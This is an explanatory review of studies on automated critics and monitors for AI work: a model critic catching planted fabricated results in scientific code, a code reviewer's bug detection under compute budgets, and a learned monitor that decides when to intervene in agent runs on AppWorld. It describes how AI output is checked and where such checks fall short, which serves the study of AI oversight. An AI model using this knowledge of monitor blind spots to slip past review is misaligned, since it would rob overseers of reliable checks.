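*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* compares a model acting as a critic with a program on scientific code. The program traced each number in a report to its source. It flagged every mismatch between the report, the results file and the log, but it couldn't detect a false result that was the same in all three. The model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications and correctly explained the fault in 21. A critic can therefore catch errors that a narrow validator misses. The 21 is less certain than the 23 because the explanations were judged after the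 experiment.

False alarms were also hard to count in the study, because the model flagged some files that the researchers had meant to be free of errors, and several of its objections were right. One file, for example, had a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. How much the model caught also depended on which deliverable the task named, so a team can't assume that a critic's accuracy will stay the same under a different prompt.

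In a post on its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes a code reviewer that found a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. But when the budget shrank, performance fell faster on model-written code, which is what a self-correction loop reviews, than on human-written code. The test included only bugs that people had already found, so it can't show how many the reviewer and the people both missed.

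An agent's critic often needs to see more than the text of the agent's work. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues restored a copy of the environment to its state after a given step, and the critic used the copy to verify what the agent had done so far. The critic then suggested a corrected next action, or gave no feedback if it found nothing wrong. In an app-based task, such a critic could look up whether a payment had gone through instead of relying on the agent's message.

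This combines the two kinds of check. The evidence comes from the environment, but a language model still decides what to look up and how to interpret the result. The critic didn't need a stronger model than the agent's own.

Li and colleagues compared the critic with three other kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on the goal, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They tried each kind at every step but the last in 1,864 runs, then let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, so they could measure both how often an intervention rescued a failing run and how often it ruined a successful one.

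On AppWorld, all four kinds of help did harm when given at a random point in a successful run. They lowered the success rate of these runs by an average of up to 14 percentage points for an agent running Gemma 4 31B and up to 32 for one running Qwen3.6 35B. Without help, the agents completed 69.0% and 65.5% of the tasks, respectively. At the highest rates of harm, intervening in every run would have to rescue about 31% of Gemma's failed runs, or 61% of Qwen's, to break even.

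The agents' uncertainty gave some warning that a run would fail, but it poorly predicted the step at which help would be most useful. Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured outcomes to choose that step, and limited how many successful runs it could interrupt. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. On AppWorld, when the monitor reviewed finished runs, Gemma's score rose from 69.0% to 73.4% and Qwen's from 65.5% to 66.5%.

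Those gains show the value of well-timed help, but not of the critic in particular. The monitor was also trained on runs scored by the benchmarks, so a company would need its own scored runs to train one the same way.

Copying the environment is simple in a benchmark but may be impossible with an airline's live booking system. A harness could instead give the critic read-only access to the current records.
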